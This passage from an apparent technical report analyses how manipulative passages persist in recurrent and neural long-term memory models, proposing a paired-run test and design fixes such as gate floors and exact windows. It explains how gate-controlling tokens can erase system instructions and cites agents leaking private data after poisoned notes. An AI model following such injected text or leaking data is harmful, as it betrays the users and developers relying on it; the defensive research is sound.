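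The same researchers, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026), later built a detector and tested it on 2,483 résumés in *CLASP*. It looks for unusual patterns in the outputs of a separate Mamba model. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 99.3 per cent for whole documents. The score averaged 91.6 per cent when the attack texts differed in structure from those in its training. A detector this accurate can keep much of the hostile text away from the memory, but it doesn't limit the effect of any text that gets through.

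### Influence falls with distance

Text can outweigh earlier text without manipulating the gate at all, because ordinary decay already favours whatever came last. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved this for a family that includes Mamba and many gated forms of linear attention. They measure the influence of a token by how much a very small change in it would change a later output. In a single layer, this influence is at most proportional to

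exp(−κ(t − s))

where s and t are the positions of the input and the output. The rate κ depends on the largest fraction of the memory that any channel keeps at any token. The closer that fraction is to 1, the slower the guaranteed decline.

Exponential decay is compatible with the heads that kept nearly everything for 8,000 tokens, because at a tiny rate it looks almost flat over that distance. The theorem applies only when each channel has its own gate and the channels don't mix, so it doesn't cover Titans, which overwrites by key and uses momentum and a deep memory. In trained Mamba models of several sizes, the measured influence fell roughly exponentially with distance.

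The attack experiments in that study used images, not language. Wang and colleagues turned small images into sequences of 1,024 pixels and trained models to name the object. Random noise in the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4 to 12.6 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes. Noise in the first 32 pixels cut it only to 65.8 per cent. A Transformer showed the opposite pattern, losing 8 per cent of its accuracy with noise at the end and 23 per cent with noise at the start.

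Input-dependent gates can't fully explain why late noise does more damage than early noise. RWKV, another model in the test, had a fixed decay in its 2023 version, according to Gu and Dao's description. It lost 68 per cent of its accuracy from noise at the end and under 2 per cent from noise at the start. A fixed gate would therefore remove the attacker's control over forgetting, but the attacker would still gain an advantage by placing text last. The size of that advantage varies greatly between designs, since H3, which also lacks input-dependent gates, lost only 13 per cent from late noise.

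In another test, the researchers replaced part of each picture with pixels from a picture of a horse. The recurrent models were much more likely to answer "horse" when the replacement came at the end of the sequence. Wang and colleagues infer that recurrent language models are especially vulnerable to hostile instructions placed after a system prompt. The prediction is reasonable, but pixel sequences contain no instructions, and language models learn in training that some early text should govern what follows.

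### What decay does to instructions

Decay weakens stored content regardless of its value, and the developer's rules usually enter the memory before a manipulative passage does, so they have had longer to fade.

Suppose a system instruction enters the memory at token 0, a manipulative passage enters at token 5,000, and someone asks a question at token 6,000. Both writes start at the same strength, no later text overwrites either, and there is no momentum. With α = 0.001, the retention is

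- instruction: 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰ = 0.25 per cent
- passage: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37 per cent

The passage is now 149 times as strong as the instruction. Waiting doesn't change this ratio, because both halve every 693 tokens from here on. The ratio depends only on α and the 5,000 tokens between them. The next table repeats the calculation with other gates. All its values are derived here, using illustrative settings.

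| α | Instruction left | Passage left | Passage relative to instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost nothing | 0.004% | 7 × 10²¹ times |
| 0.001 | 0.25% | 37% | 149 times |
| 0.0001 | 55% | 90% | 1.6 times |
| 0.00001 | 94% | 99% | 1.05 times |

A stronger gate leaves less of the passage in memory, but what remains is more dominant over the instruction to ignore such passages. A constant gate can't both clear the passage quickly, which needs a large α, and retain the instruction, which needs a small one.

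Corrections decay in the same way. A warning at token 4,000 has 14 per cent of its strength left at token 6,000, when the later passage is 2.7 times as strong. A warning at token 5,900 still has 90 per cent and is 2.5 times as strong as the passage. The poisoning study provides weak evidence of this effect in a model's behaviour. Under attack, Mamba's average score was 0.120 with a warning at the start of the prompt and 0.165 with a reminder just before the questions (averages calculated for this report). But with both it was 0.119, so differences this small may be due to chance.

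An attacker who can also control the gate can widen the gap between the passage and the instruction. If the passage begins with a token that sets α to 0.9, the instruction drops to 0.025 per cent by token 6,000, while that gate doesn't weaken the attacker's later writes. The passage would then be about 1,490 times as strong as the instruction (derived here).

These ratios compare writes and don't measure behaviour. The instruction may be stored under keys that later queries use more often, and surprise may have made one write larger than the other. But to match the passage at α = 0.001, the instruction's original write would have to be 149 times as large.

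### Losing the trained starting state

In the Titans rule, M₀ fades at the same rate as an instruction at token 0, so if α = 0.001, only 0.25 per cent of M₀ remains at token 6,000. An input that drives the gate to 1 can remove any useful defaults in M₀ for the rest of the session without storing any content of its own.

Comparing two memories can make the loss of M₀ look like recovery. Suppose two copies start from M₀ and read the same text, but one also receives an erasing input. The difference between them shrinks over time, partly because the undisturbed copy is losing M₀ as well. They may end up nearly identical after both have lost it (derived here). A test of drift should therefore also compare each copy with the model as trained. A gate that ignores the input and makes the memory decay towards M₀ would address both the input's control over erasure and the loss of M₀. For a simple linear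 classifier with fixed decay, Thapliyal (2026) proves in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* that a limited change in the input has a limited effect.

### When an open gate helps

An input-dependent gate can also remove text from memory once it is no longer relevant. Gu and Dao describe a model resetting its memory between unrelated documents so that the first does not affect how it processes the second.

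If the topic changes at token 5,500 in the example above and the gate rises to 0.9 for that one token, only 3.7 per cent of the manipulative passage remains at token 6,000. A constant gate of 0.001 would have left ten times as much. The instruction shrinks by the same factor, so the passage is still 149 times as strong as the instruction (derived here). The reset is useful mainly if the model keeps its instructions somewhere the gate can't erase them.

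Attention can provide such a place. A layer with full attention can read the system instruction from token 6,000 as directly as from token 10, which may be why Jamba and Nemotron lost so little in the retrieval test. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that attention recovers information that the recurrent layers have overwritten. Attention also keeps the hostile passage readable, as in Kimi K3, so restoring the instruction does not determine which of the two the model will follow.

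Titans offers less of this protection than a hybrid with full attention. Its persistent memory is a set of trained vectors placed before the text. These vectors stay fixed and do not decay, but they hold knowledge from training, not the instruction for a particular conversation. In the variant that uses memory as a context, attention covers only the current segment, the persistent vectors and what the neural memory returns. Once the opening segment has passed, the model can retrieve an instruction given there only through the neural memory.

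A developer could repeat the instruction every 693 tokens, which at α = 0.001 would keep the latest copy at half strength or more. The memory would write each new copy more strongly if the earlier ones had faded more. However, a token that drove the gate to 1 would still erase every copy, leaving the memory without the instruction until the next repetition (derived here).

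## Measuring how long the influence lasts in behaviour

Retention and half-life describe what a passage leaves in the memory's weights. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the model also needs to know how long the passage affects its answers and actions, which can be shorter or much longer than the trace in the weights lasts. The direct way to measure this is to run the model on texts that differ in a single passage and track how long its behaviour differs. The procedure proposed below combines measurements researchers have made on related models.

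### The paired-run test

1. Take a long, ordinary text and choose a point at which to insert a passage of, say, 200 tokens. Prepare one version without the passage and three with it: an ordinary passage, an odd but harmless one and a manipulative one. The three passages have the same number of tokens, so that everything after them has the same position and falls into the same chunks.
2. Run the model on every version. After the insertion point, all versions continue with exactly the same text.
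3. Stop at fixed checkpoints, such as 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens after the passage. Copy everything the model carries forward, including momentum and any attention cache. Ask a fixed set of probe questions on the copy and then discard it. Otherwise the model would write the probes into the memory under test.
4. At each checkpoint, record how far each run differs from the run with the ordinary passage in its memory weights, its output probabilities and its conduct.
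5. Repeat this with many texts, passages and insertion points, and continue well past the training length.
6. Repeat it again with the model writing part of the later text itself.

The version without a passage shows how much any insertion matters, but its later tokens are all in different positions, so the ordinary passage is the better control. The odd but harmless passage separates the effect of strangeness from the effect of manipulation. To illustrate, suppose that after 5,000 tokens the probabilities differ from those of the version without a passage by 0.03 for the ordinary passage, 0.05 for the odd one and 0.14 for the manipulative one. Of that 0.14, about 0.03 comes from inserting any passage, 0.02 from strangeness and 0.09 from the manipulative content.

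For the weights, the useful measures for each layer and head are the size of the difference divided by the size of the control memory, and the angle between the two memories. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) shows why size alone isn't enough. In models that read tables with causal linear attention, the size of the recurrent state drifted as the tables grew. Retraining the models to read from a state of fixed size did not stop their performance from declining. The state's direction still turned steadily away from its direction at the training length of 1,000 rows, most strongly in the deeper layers.

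Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compare output probabilities in Effective Remembrance using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If one run gives two answers probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent and the other gives them 50 and 50, the distance is 0.2. Two other distance measures gave curves of much the same shape, so the choice of measure matters little. They cut off the beginning of a text, which tests the effect of all the early content together, whereas inserting a passage isolates the effect of that passage.

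A needle test covers only the planted claim. The probes should cover that claim as well as related and unrelated topics, and some should test what the passage may have erased, such as an earlier instruction.

Behaviour here means what the model does when nobody asks about the passage, such as which product it recommends, whether it sends an email, and whether it follows the developer's rules. Scoring needs to allow for the influence changing form. In a study of hidden influence described below, the planted recommendation sometimes drifted from one political party to another over long conversations, and a scorer looking for the exact name counted that as no effect.

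Running a model past its training length exposes the unfamiliar memory states described earlier. In a Mamba-2 with 130 million parameters, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that the spread of the state's values at token 8,192 was almost twice that at token 2,048, the training length. Chen and colleagues found that the part of Mamba-2 that holds only the last four tokens was much more stable. A paired run can also be falsely reassuring at these lengths, because if both copies start to produce nonsense, their answers may become equally bad and the difference between them may shrink. The quality of the control run's answers therefore needs recording too.

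### A worked example

The hypothetical test results below show how much more a manipulative passage affects the model than the ordinary passage does. The weight difference is a fraction of its value just after the passage, and conduct is the extra share of conversations in which the model recommends the attacker's product.

| Tokens after the passage | Weight difference | Probe difference | Conduct, percentage points |
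|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 57 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 55 |
| 4,000 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 50 |
| 8,000 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 42 |
| Fitted half-life | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 15,500 tokens |

The tester should set the pass criterion before running any tests. For example, it could require the probe difference to stay below 0.02 and the excess in conduct below 1 percentage point, from 5,000 tokens after the passage until four times the training length. The 5,000-token starting point should depend on the application, such as how soon an agent could make a payment after reading a web page.

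This model fails, although a tester who had looked only at the weights would have passed it. By 8,000 tokens the weights have almost recovered, but the model still recommends the product in 42 per cent more of the conversations. If the fitted curves held, the probes would meet the criterion after about 13,000 tokens, but the model's behaviour would not meet it until about 92,000.

A limit of 1 per cent also requires enough runs. If the unwanted conduct never occurs in the control or in 300 independent runs with the passage, its true rate with the passage is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Thirty such runs would support a limit of only about 10 per cent.

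Half-lives are easy to misread when an effect stops fading before it reaches zero. Suppose a probe difference starts at 0.40 and falls towards 0.10, with the part above 0.10 halving every 1,000 tokens. After 8,000 tokens it is 0.101. A simple exponential curve through the first and last points gives a half-life of about 4,000 tokens and predicts a difference of 0.0004 after 40,000 tokens. The true difference would still be 0.10 (derived here). The fitted curve should therefore include a constant that can be above zero, and a pass should rest only on measured checkpoints.

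Averaging over texts can also hide slow recovery, because later text on the same topic may overwrite the passage while text on another topic may leave it in memory. An evaluation should report the two kinds of continuation in separate columns and use the slower recovery to determine how long the influence lasts.

### Why weights and behaviour can disagree

Many models rescale what they read from a memory before using it, and this can cancel the effect of forgetting. *Retentive Network* (2023) introduced a recurrent design that decays its memory at a fixed rate and normalises the output of each head, so multiplying that output by any positive number before normalisation makes no difference. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) proves that a common method, dividing a vector by its root mean square, gives the same result when the whole weight matrix is shrunk.

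In a linear memory, such as a matrix, the gate multiplies the whole matrix by 1 − α. This shrinks the output by the same factor, and normalisation then reverses the shrinkage. Forgetting therefore has no effect on what the rest of the model receives until new content arrives.

Suppose a memory's output has two components, with the manipulative passage contributing 2 to the first and everything else in the memory contributing 2 to the second. Normalisation turns (2, 2) into (1, 1). If nothing new is stored, 693 tokens of decay at α = 0.001 halve the output to (1, 1), which normalisation leaves unchanged. If new text has added 1 to the second component by then, the output is (1, 2), which normalisation turns into about (0.63, 1.26). In that case the passage has lost half its strength in the weights but only 37 per cent of its effect on the normalised output, and the new content caused all of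 that 37 per cent loss (derived here).

With a normalised read, the passage's effect on behaviour depends on its share of the memory, not its absolute size. The weight measure above therefore divides by the size of the control memory. Without that division, a long stretch of filler that the model barely stores might look like a recovery period in the weights while leaving behaviour unchanged.

This argument does not fully hold for a nearly empty memory. Practical normalisation adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, so such a memory does lose influence as it shrinks. *Power law graph attention* (2026) gives an example in which doubling a tiny input nearly doubles the normalised result, from 0.0995 to 0.1961. With the constant used in that example, about one millionth, an output that starts at a typical size of 1 would have to shrink a thousandfold before the constant reduced the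 normalised result by 29 per cent. That takes about 6,900 tokens at α = 0.001 with no new content (derived here). The cancellation also requires the gate to shrink everything equally. With one gate value per channel, as in Kimi K3, forgetting changes the direction of the output as well as its size. In a deep memory, whether the factor cancels depends on the activation function.

Normalisation lets influence outlast its trace in the weights. The frozen-model experiment in *Titans Revisited* suggests almost the opposite, because updating the memory alone barely changed performance. Di Nepi and colleagues trained the model on 30 per cent of a collection of news articles, then let the memory learn from another 60 per cent. Accuracy and the F1 score at first changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further passes slowly made them worse. One explanation they offer is that the frozen parts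 compute keys and values in a way that no longer suits the changing memory.

Without the trained memory, accuracy on filling in hidden words fell from 5.51 to 5.23 per cent. The model may therefore use its memory but still be insensitive to many of the changes that later reading makes to it.

Drift would be less of a concern if this result held generally, but the experiment can't establish that it does. The models were small, and for the word-filling comparison they read 128 tokens at a time in chunks of 32. An average score is also a poor way to detect manipulation. A change in the fourth decimal place can mean several changed predictions in every 10,000, which is enough for an attacker who wants a single product recommended. A paired run on the same models, with probes about a planted claim, would show whether the insensitivity extends to targeted content.

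A passage's effect on behaviour can outlast its effect on both of the other measures, because a choice changes only when the scores cross a threshold. Suppose an agent always picks the option with the higher score, and without the passage option A scores 0.1 higher than option B. The passage adds 2 to B's score, and this addition halves every 693 tokens. The agent picks B for about 3,000 tokens, until the addition falls below 0.1, and then switches back to A. If A's lead had been 1, the agent would have switched back after 693 tokens (derived here). Recovery times can therefore differ widely even when the memory fades at the same rate, and the closest decisions recover last. A good set of probes includes some on which the control run is nearly undecided.

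Weights can also differ without affecting behaviour. The planted content may be stored under keys that no query has yet come close to, or the differences may cancel in the output, as in the earlier two-weight example.

### Routes that outlive the first write

The forget gate acts on only one memory, so influence that has already moved elsewhere in the model fades at whatever rate applies there, if it fades at all.

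The most obvious place for a passage's influence to remain is the attention cache, which stores the keys and values that full-attention layers read. Removing the passage's own entries may not remove all of its influence, because the model computed the keys and values of later tokens while those tokens could still attend to the passage.

The influence can also persist in higher layers, whose memories store input that lower memories have already altered. Suppose a passage leaves a difference of 1 in a lower memory with α = 0.01, and at each token 0.1 per cent of the remaining difference passes into a higher memory with α = 0.0001. The difference in the higher memory peaks at about 0.1 after some 465 tokens, then declines with a half-life of 6,930 tokens. After 5,000 tokens it is still 0.06, while the lower memory has no measurable trace of the passage (derived here, treating both memories as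 linear). A test that records only the layer with the largest initial difference would miss the remaining influence.

Some designs add slow memories on purpose. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chain of small networks that update at different intervals. The fast ones adapt quickly but hold information briefly, and the slow ones hold it for longer. When a fast network loses something, a slower one may still have it and can return it through the fast network's starting values. The paper presents this loop as a way to make important knowledge hard to forget, but nothing in the general rule separates important knowledge from a planted claim that the networks have learned equally well. The rule also has no forgetting term of its own, although the optimiser that supplies the updates could include weight decay.

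Their model Hope combines this chain with a Titans-style memory that learns its own update rule. Its evaluations cover continual learning, long documents, recall and language modelling, but don't test whether a manipulative passage can reach the slow networks. In one variant, a fast network returns to its starting values at the end of each context, and the next slower network learns those values. If the slower network continues to learn during use and has learned from the passage, the reset could bring the influence back (derived here).

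Slow updates also affect how long a test must run. Suppose a network updates its weights only every 16,384 tokens. A passage at token 1,000 can't change the weights before token 16,384, so a paired run that stops at token 10,000 would miss the change.

To find out which route matters, a tester can swap parts between the two runs, for example by giving the control run the other run's memory but keeping its own attention cache. Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, swapped cached states computed from identical text. One kind of attack always worked when all the states came from the attacked run, but it worked in 7 per cent of cases when only the first turn's states did and in 20 per cent when only the later turns' states did. Testing routes only one at a time can therefore miss a strong combined effect.

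### When the model rewrites the claim

An influence is most likely to last indefinitely through the model's own output. When a model repeats a planted claim in an answer, it then reads that answer as input and writes the claim into memory again. The same can happen when it writes a summary or note and reads it later.

At α = 0.001, 61 per cent of a write remains after 500 tokens. If the model restores the missing 39 per cent every 500 tokens, the claim returns to full strength each time and persists for as long as the conversation lasts, even though the gate keeps decaying it. The next table gives the condition for sustaining a claim under other gates (derived here).

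| α | Left after 500 tokens | Rewrite needed every 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | 61% | 39% |
| 0.0001 | 95% | 4.9% |
| 0.00001 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Weaker rewrites can still sustain part of the influence. If each rewrite restores 20 percentage points, however much remains, the claim settles at about 51 per cent of its original strength at α = 0.001. In a memory that corrects its errors, suppose one token in every 500 states the full claim and corrects a tenth of the current error. This holds the claim at about 22 per cent, while ten such tokens in a row every 500 tokens hold it at about 83 per cent. These figures, derived here, give the strength just after a rewrite.

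The influence can die out if the model repeats the claim less firmly as its memory of it fades. At α = 0.001 and 500-token intervals, about 61 per cent of the stored trace is left after each interval. If each rewrite adds back a fixed proportion of what is left, the claim survives only if that proportion is at least 65 per cent, because 0.61 × 1.65 is about 1. Below that, the trace ends every cycle weaker than the one before (derived here). Language models often repeat a claim from memory in the same confident wording whether the stored trace is strong or weak, and such a model would be closer to the case with constant rewrites.

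The paired run therefore has two versions. The fixed version uses the same later text in both runs and measures how fast the memory itself recovers, while the free version lets the model write the later text and also measures whether the influence renews itself. If the influence had a half-life of 700 tokens in the fixed version but did not decline in the free one, that would suggest that the model's own text was writing it back into memory. The free version needs several random seeds per text, because two runs can diverge through chance differences in wording alone. Comparing two control runs with different seeds shows the size of this divergence.

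### Evidence from cached states and text memories

Three studies from 2026 measured how long hostile content influences a model through other kinds of memory. None of these memories has a forget gate like the one in Titans, so the results apply to neural long-term memory only by analogy.

Dobre and colleagues studied the attention cache of models that read both images and text. A manipulated image led the model to recommend a particular product or political party much later in the conversation. When the model could no longer attend to the image, ordinary attacks never worked. Attacks optimised to persist worked in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of cases for two of the four targets and in 40 to 60 per cent for the others. Success generally fell as the conversation grew longer. For one target, counting the best of three attempts for each image, the strongest attacks still succeeded for 85 per cent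 of images after 100 further turns, up to about 40,000 tokens. The average over attempts was 42 per cent.

The influence had moved into the cached states of later, harmless text. When the researchers rebuilt those states from the same text with a clean image, the attack never worked. Limiting attention to recent tokens wasn't enough to stop it. In one of the models, 40 of the 48 layers attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, yet the attack succeeded in 73 per cent of conversations after six harmless turns. The attack could also survive when a summary that never mentioned the target replaced the whole conversation, provided the system kept the summary's cached states.

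These attackers had full access to the model's weights, which users of a closed model don't have. Even so, the gap between 0 per cent and 80 per cent matters for the paired-run test, because testing with a manipulative passage from the web measures how long influence lasts by default, not how long a prepared attacker could make it last. A repeatedly rewritten neural memory could carry influence in a similar way, with the first passage's effects being stored again as the memory processes later harmless text, but nobody appears to have shown this.

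In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) tested two AI agents that keep written notes between sessions. Once a malicious instruction was in the notes, they gave the agent up to five harmless tasks and then one that could trigger the instruction. The table shows how often the instruction caused a leak of private information.

| Task | Agent | No harmless tasks first | After five |
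|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Claude Code | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Calendar | OpenClaw | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Email | Claude Code | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Email | OpenClaw | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| Shared documents | Claude Code | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| Shared documents | OpenClaw | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Form | Claude Code | 86.7% | 50.0% |
| Form | OpenClaw | 83.3% | 66.7% |

The instruction was still active in all eight settings. Huang and colleagues report no general, steady decay, and some rates rose between checkpoints. But all eight were lower after five tasks than at the start, and the average fell from 80 to 67 per cent (calculated here). The percentages move in steps of 3.3 points, which suggests about 30 trials for each, so the small drops could be due to chance. The drops for OpenClaw's email task and Claude Code's form task are harder to attribute to chance. Stored text doesn't shrink, so something else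 must have weakened its effect, perhaps competition from newer notes.

*MemoryDojo* covers longer sequences and measures the survival of the original poisoned entry separately from its spread into later entries. In the A-MEM system, about 40 per cent of the sessions that retrieved poisoned entries retrieved at least one later copy (calculated for this report). This copying is the text version of rewriting, and deleting the original entry would have left the copies in place.

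The same benchmark shows that a system can retrieve poison without acting on it. With unoptimised payloads, sessions that retrieved the poison acted on it about a quarter of the time in four of the five systems and 14 per cent of the time in the other. When tasks came from several domains, the influence on conduct declined over later sessions in four systems, but in Letta it stayed at around 15 per cent of sessions more than 30 sessions later. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, however, Letta's retrieval rate dropped to 8 per cent and the attack had no later effect on conduct. A persistence result from an almost empty memory may therefore not hold for a full one, so the paired-run test should insert passages both early and late in a text.

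*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that updating a model's weights during use can weaken its safety training.

### Tokens, clock time and completed actions

A forget gate acts once per token and does nothing between tokens. At α = 0.001, a write loses half its strength in about 14 seconds if an agent reads 50 tokens a second, but in about a week if a user and an assistant exchange only 100 tokens a day (derived here). If a service saves the memory and loads it a month later, the write loses no strength in between.

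A promise that the model forgets within a day therefore holds only if the model reads a minimum amount each day, or if a rule outside the gate deletes saved memories by date. *Nested Learning* notes that knowledge from this kind of memory doesn't persist once the context is gone. That is true if the service discards the memory at the end of a session. If the service saves the memory to give users continuity, it also saves any manipulation the memory contains.

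An influence that fades can still have permanent results. Suppose a passage gives an agent a 10 per cent chance of making an improper payment at its first opportunity, another opportunity comes every 500 tokens, and the chance shrinks in proportion to retention at α = 0.001. The chance at any one opportunity soon becomes negligible, but the chance of at least one improper payment is about 23 per cent (derived here, treating the opportunities as independent). *MemoryDojo* gives a real example. With a memory full of earlier conversations, the system Memora carried out the attacker's aim in only 5 per cent of later tasks, but at least once in 45 per cent of the task sequences.

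Even complete forgetting does not undo an email the agent has sent or a payment it has made, so the measure of behaviour should count everything the agent has done since reading the passage, as well as what it would do at each checkpoint. If the agent later reads a message it sent or a file it edited, it writes the content into memory again, which may bring the influence back.

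## Changing the design so that a limit holds

A limit holds for every input only if the gate has a floor, writes have a maximum size, momentum stays below 1, and differences between memories shrink on every text. Training does not reliably produce these conditions, but a designer can build some of them into the update rule. Most of the changes below come from research on performance, so how they would affect manipulation must be inferred mainly from the equations. The calculations omit momentum.

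### A floor under the gate

A designer can replace the trained gate with a fixed minimum whenever its value falls below that minimum. Another way is to multiply the fraction kept at each token by a constant c slightly below 1:

Mₜ = c(1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

With c = 0.9999, the memory loses at least 0.01 per cent of its content at every token, even if the trained gate is at 0, so no write can have a half-life above about 6,930 tokens.

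Chen and colleagues strengthened the decay and weakened the writes in Mamba-2 without retraining it. The modified model kept working on texts of more than 64,000 tokens, where the original collapses, though they measured only performance.

Only the stronger decay makes a hostile passage fade sooner (derived here). Mamba-2 adds its writes together, so weakening them all by the same factor shrinks the whole memory by that factor and leaves every half-life and every passage's share of the memory unchanged. With extra decay of c = 0.9999, a head that kept 99.7 per cent of the first token after 8,000 tokens would keep only about 45 per cent. The bound on its accumulated writes would fall from 2.7 million to 10,000 times the largest write, which is still too loose to restrict an attacker.

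A floor also removes useful content. After further training, one of Chen and colleagues' models could find a five-digit number in a text of 256,000 tokens. With this floor, the memory would keep less than one part in 100 billion of what it had stored about a number at the start of that text (derived here).

In their looped models, Kavuncu and Hafez tested something close to a floor under an input-dependent gate. The gated model recalled 70.5 per cent of earlier rows exactly. Adding a fixed decay of 0.1 per pass lowered this to 53.0 per cent, about the same as the model with no gate. That decay is a thousand times as strong as a floor of 0.0001, so the result shows that added decay reduces recall, but not how much a floor would reduce it in a language model.

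Other fixes for long text can make drift last longer. LongMamba, which Chen and colleagues used for comparison, halves the number Δ, which controls both writing and forgetting in Mamba-2. This doubles every half-life (derived here). LongMamba more than tripled the length of text the model could handle, but the model still collapsed eventually. Cao lengthens the slowest timescale as the text grows and reports large gains in long-text retrieval for Mamba-2. A floor of 0.0001 would stop that lengthening at about 10,000 tokens.

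Training on longer sequences can also teach a model to forget, but Chen and colleagues needed up to 50 billion tokens for some models, a sixth of the original training data. Even after this training, the gate has no guaranteed minimum.

### A limit on the size of the whole memory

Chen and colleagues also tried limiting the memory directly. After each update, if the memory's size exceeds a threshold p, their rule scales it back:

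Mₜ ← pMₜ/‖Mₜ‖

The threshold bounds the total drift for every input, but it doesn't make any particular write fade. If later text adds little and the total drift stays below the threshold, a hostile passage's write can remain at full strength indefinitely.

The rule also lets an attacker erase earlier content. Suppose p = 10 and an instruction fills the memory to that size. A write of size 90 in an unrelated direction brings the total to about 90.6, and rescaling to 10 then leaves about 11 per cent of the instruction (derived here, with illustrative numbers). The size of each write therefore needs its own limit.

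The method prevented the collapse on long text but did much worse than the other changes on short text. Chen and colleagues suggest that it disturbs the relative sizes of the heads. It also slows prompt processing, because the rescaling prevents the usual parallel computation.

*It's All Connected* introduces Memora, a model with a similar limit built in. Its weights are never negative and add up to a fixed total, so a write can only move weight from one place to another. Forgetting makes the weights more equal. Memora found 92.1 per cent of needles on average in needle-in-a-haystack tests, so a memory of fixed total size can still perform well. The limit restricts how much the memory holds, but not whose content it holds.

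### An exact window

A window removes old content completely. It is simplest in an additive memory such as Mamba-2's, which starts empty and holds a sum of separate writes. If wᵢ is the write at token i, then

Mₜ = Σ R(i,t)wᵢ, for all i from 1 to t

Suppose the window should cover the last r tokens. The memory as it stood r tokens ago, Mₜ₋ᵣ, contains exactly the writes that should go. Since then, the gates have multiplied all of them by the same number, R(t−r,t). Shrinking the old memory by that number and subtracting it cancels every one:

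Mₜ − R(t−r,t)Mₜ₋ᵣ = Σ R(i,t)wᵢ, for i from t−r+1 to t

For example, three writes of size 1 under a constant gate of 0.1 leave 0.81 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.71 in memory. The memory held 1 after the first token, so a two-token window subtracts 0.81 × 1 and leaves 1.9, the sum of the last two writes after decay.

Chen and colleagues keep both memories and update them in parallel. They store the retention between the two as a running sum and recompute the exponential at each step, because multiplying many gate values directly can accumulate rounding errors. The method doubles the computation and memory needed to generate text. It also works for other additive designs, including RetNet and some versions of RWKV. It prevented the collapse on long text, as their other changes did, but they did not test it against hostile content.

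The cut is exact only within one layer. With a window of 8,000 tokens, the first layer still holds a hostile passage from token 1,000 at token 8,500, so its output carries a trace of the passage, which the second layer stores. By token 16,000 the passage has left the first layer's window, but the second layer still holds that trace.

Each further layer adds almost another full window. Chen and colleagues use the same reasoning for Mamba-2's short convolution, which covers four tokens per layer and up to 192 tokens across 48 layers. With windows of 8,000 tokens, influence could travel about 384,000 tokens across 48 layers. To keep the total reach within 8,000 tokens, each layer's window could be only about 167 tokens (derived here). A developer could instead rerun the whole model on the last 8,000 tokens, but this would take much more computation.

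Subtraction also gives the wrong result when the memory learns by gradient descent, because each write depends on what the memory already holds. Suppose a memory with one weight and no forgetting holds a planted value of 1. The next token gives the correct value, 0, and the memory corrects half of its error, which leaves 0.5. Subtracting the planted 1 then gives −0.5, but a memory that had never stored the planted value would hold 0. The subtraction removes the planted value but not the memory's later correction for it, which leaves an error in the opposite direction (derived here).

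In a matrix memory, each token multiplies the old content by a matrix, (1 − α)I − 2θkkᵀ, that depends only on that token. Multiplying the old memory by the product of these matrices, instead of by one retention value, makes the subtraction exact again. In the example, the product is 0.5, so the subtraction gives 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. The method requires an extra matrix for every head, which the model has to update as the window moves (derived here).

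A deep memory has no such matrix, because the effect of old content on each gradient depends on that content. An exact window would require restarting the memory from M₀ and reprocessing the last r tokens. The simplest hard limit is to reset the memory to M₀ at fixed intervals, which discards everything useful along with the hostile passage.

### Forgetting as a penalty

Behrouz and colleagues place forgetting in a broader framework called Miras. It describes a memory by four choices: its structure, its loss, the penalty that governs retention, and the algorithm that updates it. In this view, each update solves a small optimisation problem. The new memory is the M that minimises

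⟨M − Mₜ₋₁, ∇ℓ⟩ + (1/2θ)‖M − Mₜ₋₁‖² + (λ/2)‖M‖²

The first term rewards learning the current token. The second penalises moving far from the previous memory, and the third is the weight-decay penalty that produces the forget gate. A designer can change how strongly a token changes the memory by choosing a different loss, and can change the value the memory decays toward by choosing a different weight-decay penalty.

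Some penalties that look stricter than ordinary decay give a weaker guarantee. Behrouz and colleagues propose one that both shrinks each weight and subtracts a fixed amount from its size at every step, and sets small weights to exactly zero. This can erase a trace that ordinary decay would leave at a tiny value. But if a weight is 5 in one copy of the memory and 5.1 in another, subtracting the same amount from both leaves them 0.1 apart. Until one of them reaches zero, only the ordinary shrinking brings them closer (derived here).

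### Capping the pull of extreme tokens

Yaad is the Miras model for outliers. It uses a form of the Huber loss, which statisticians use to stop a few extreme data points from dominating a fit. Small errors count by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size. With δ as the boundary between small and large, the update is

- if the error is at most δₜ: Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ₂
- if the error is larger: Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ − θₜδₜ∇ℓ₁

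Here ℓ₂ is the squared error and ℓ₁ is the absolute error. For example, a matrix memory that stores single numbers might correct a tenth of each error up to a boundary of δ = 0.2. An error of 0.05 would then produce a write of 0.005, and errors of 0.2, 1 and 4 would all produce a write of 0.02.

Yaad performed well in ordinary tests. With 1.3 billion parameters, it reached a perplexity of 15.18 on Wikipedia text, compared with 16.42 for Gated DeltaNet. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On the hardest needle test, version W at 4,000 tokens, Yaad found 67.4 per cent of needles, while Gated DeltaNet found 24.4 per cent.

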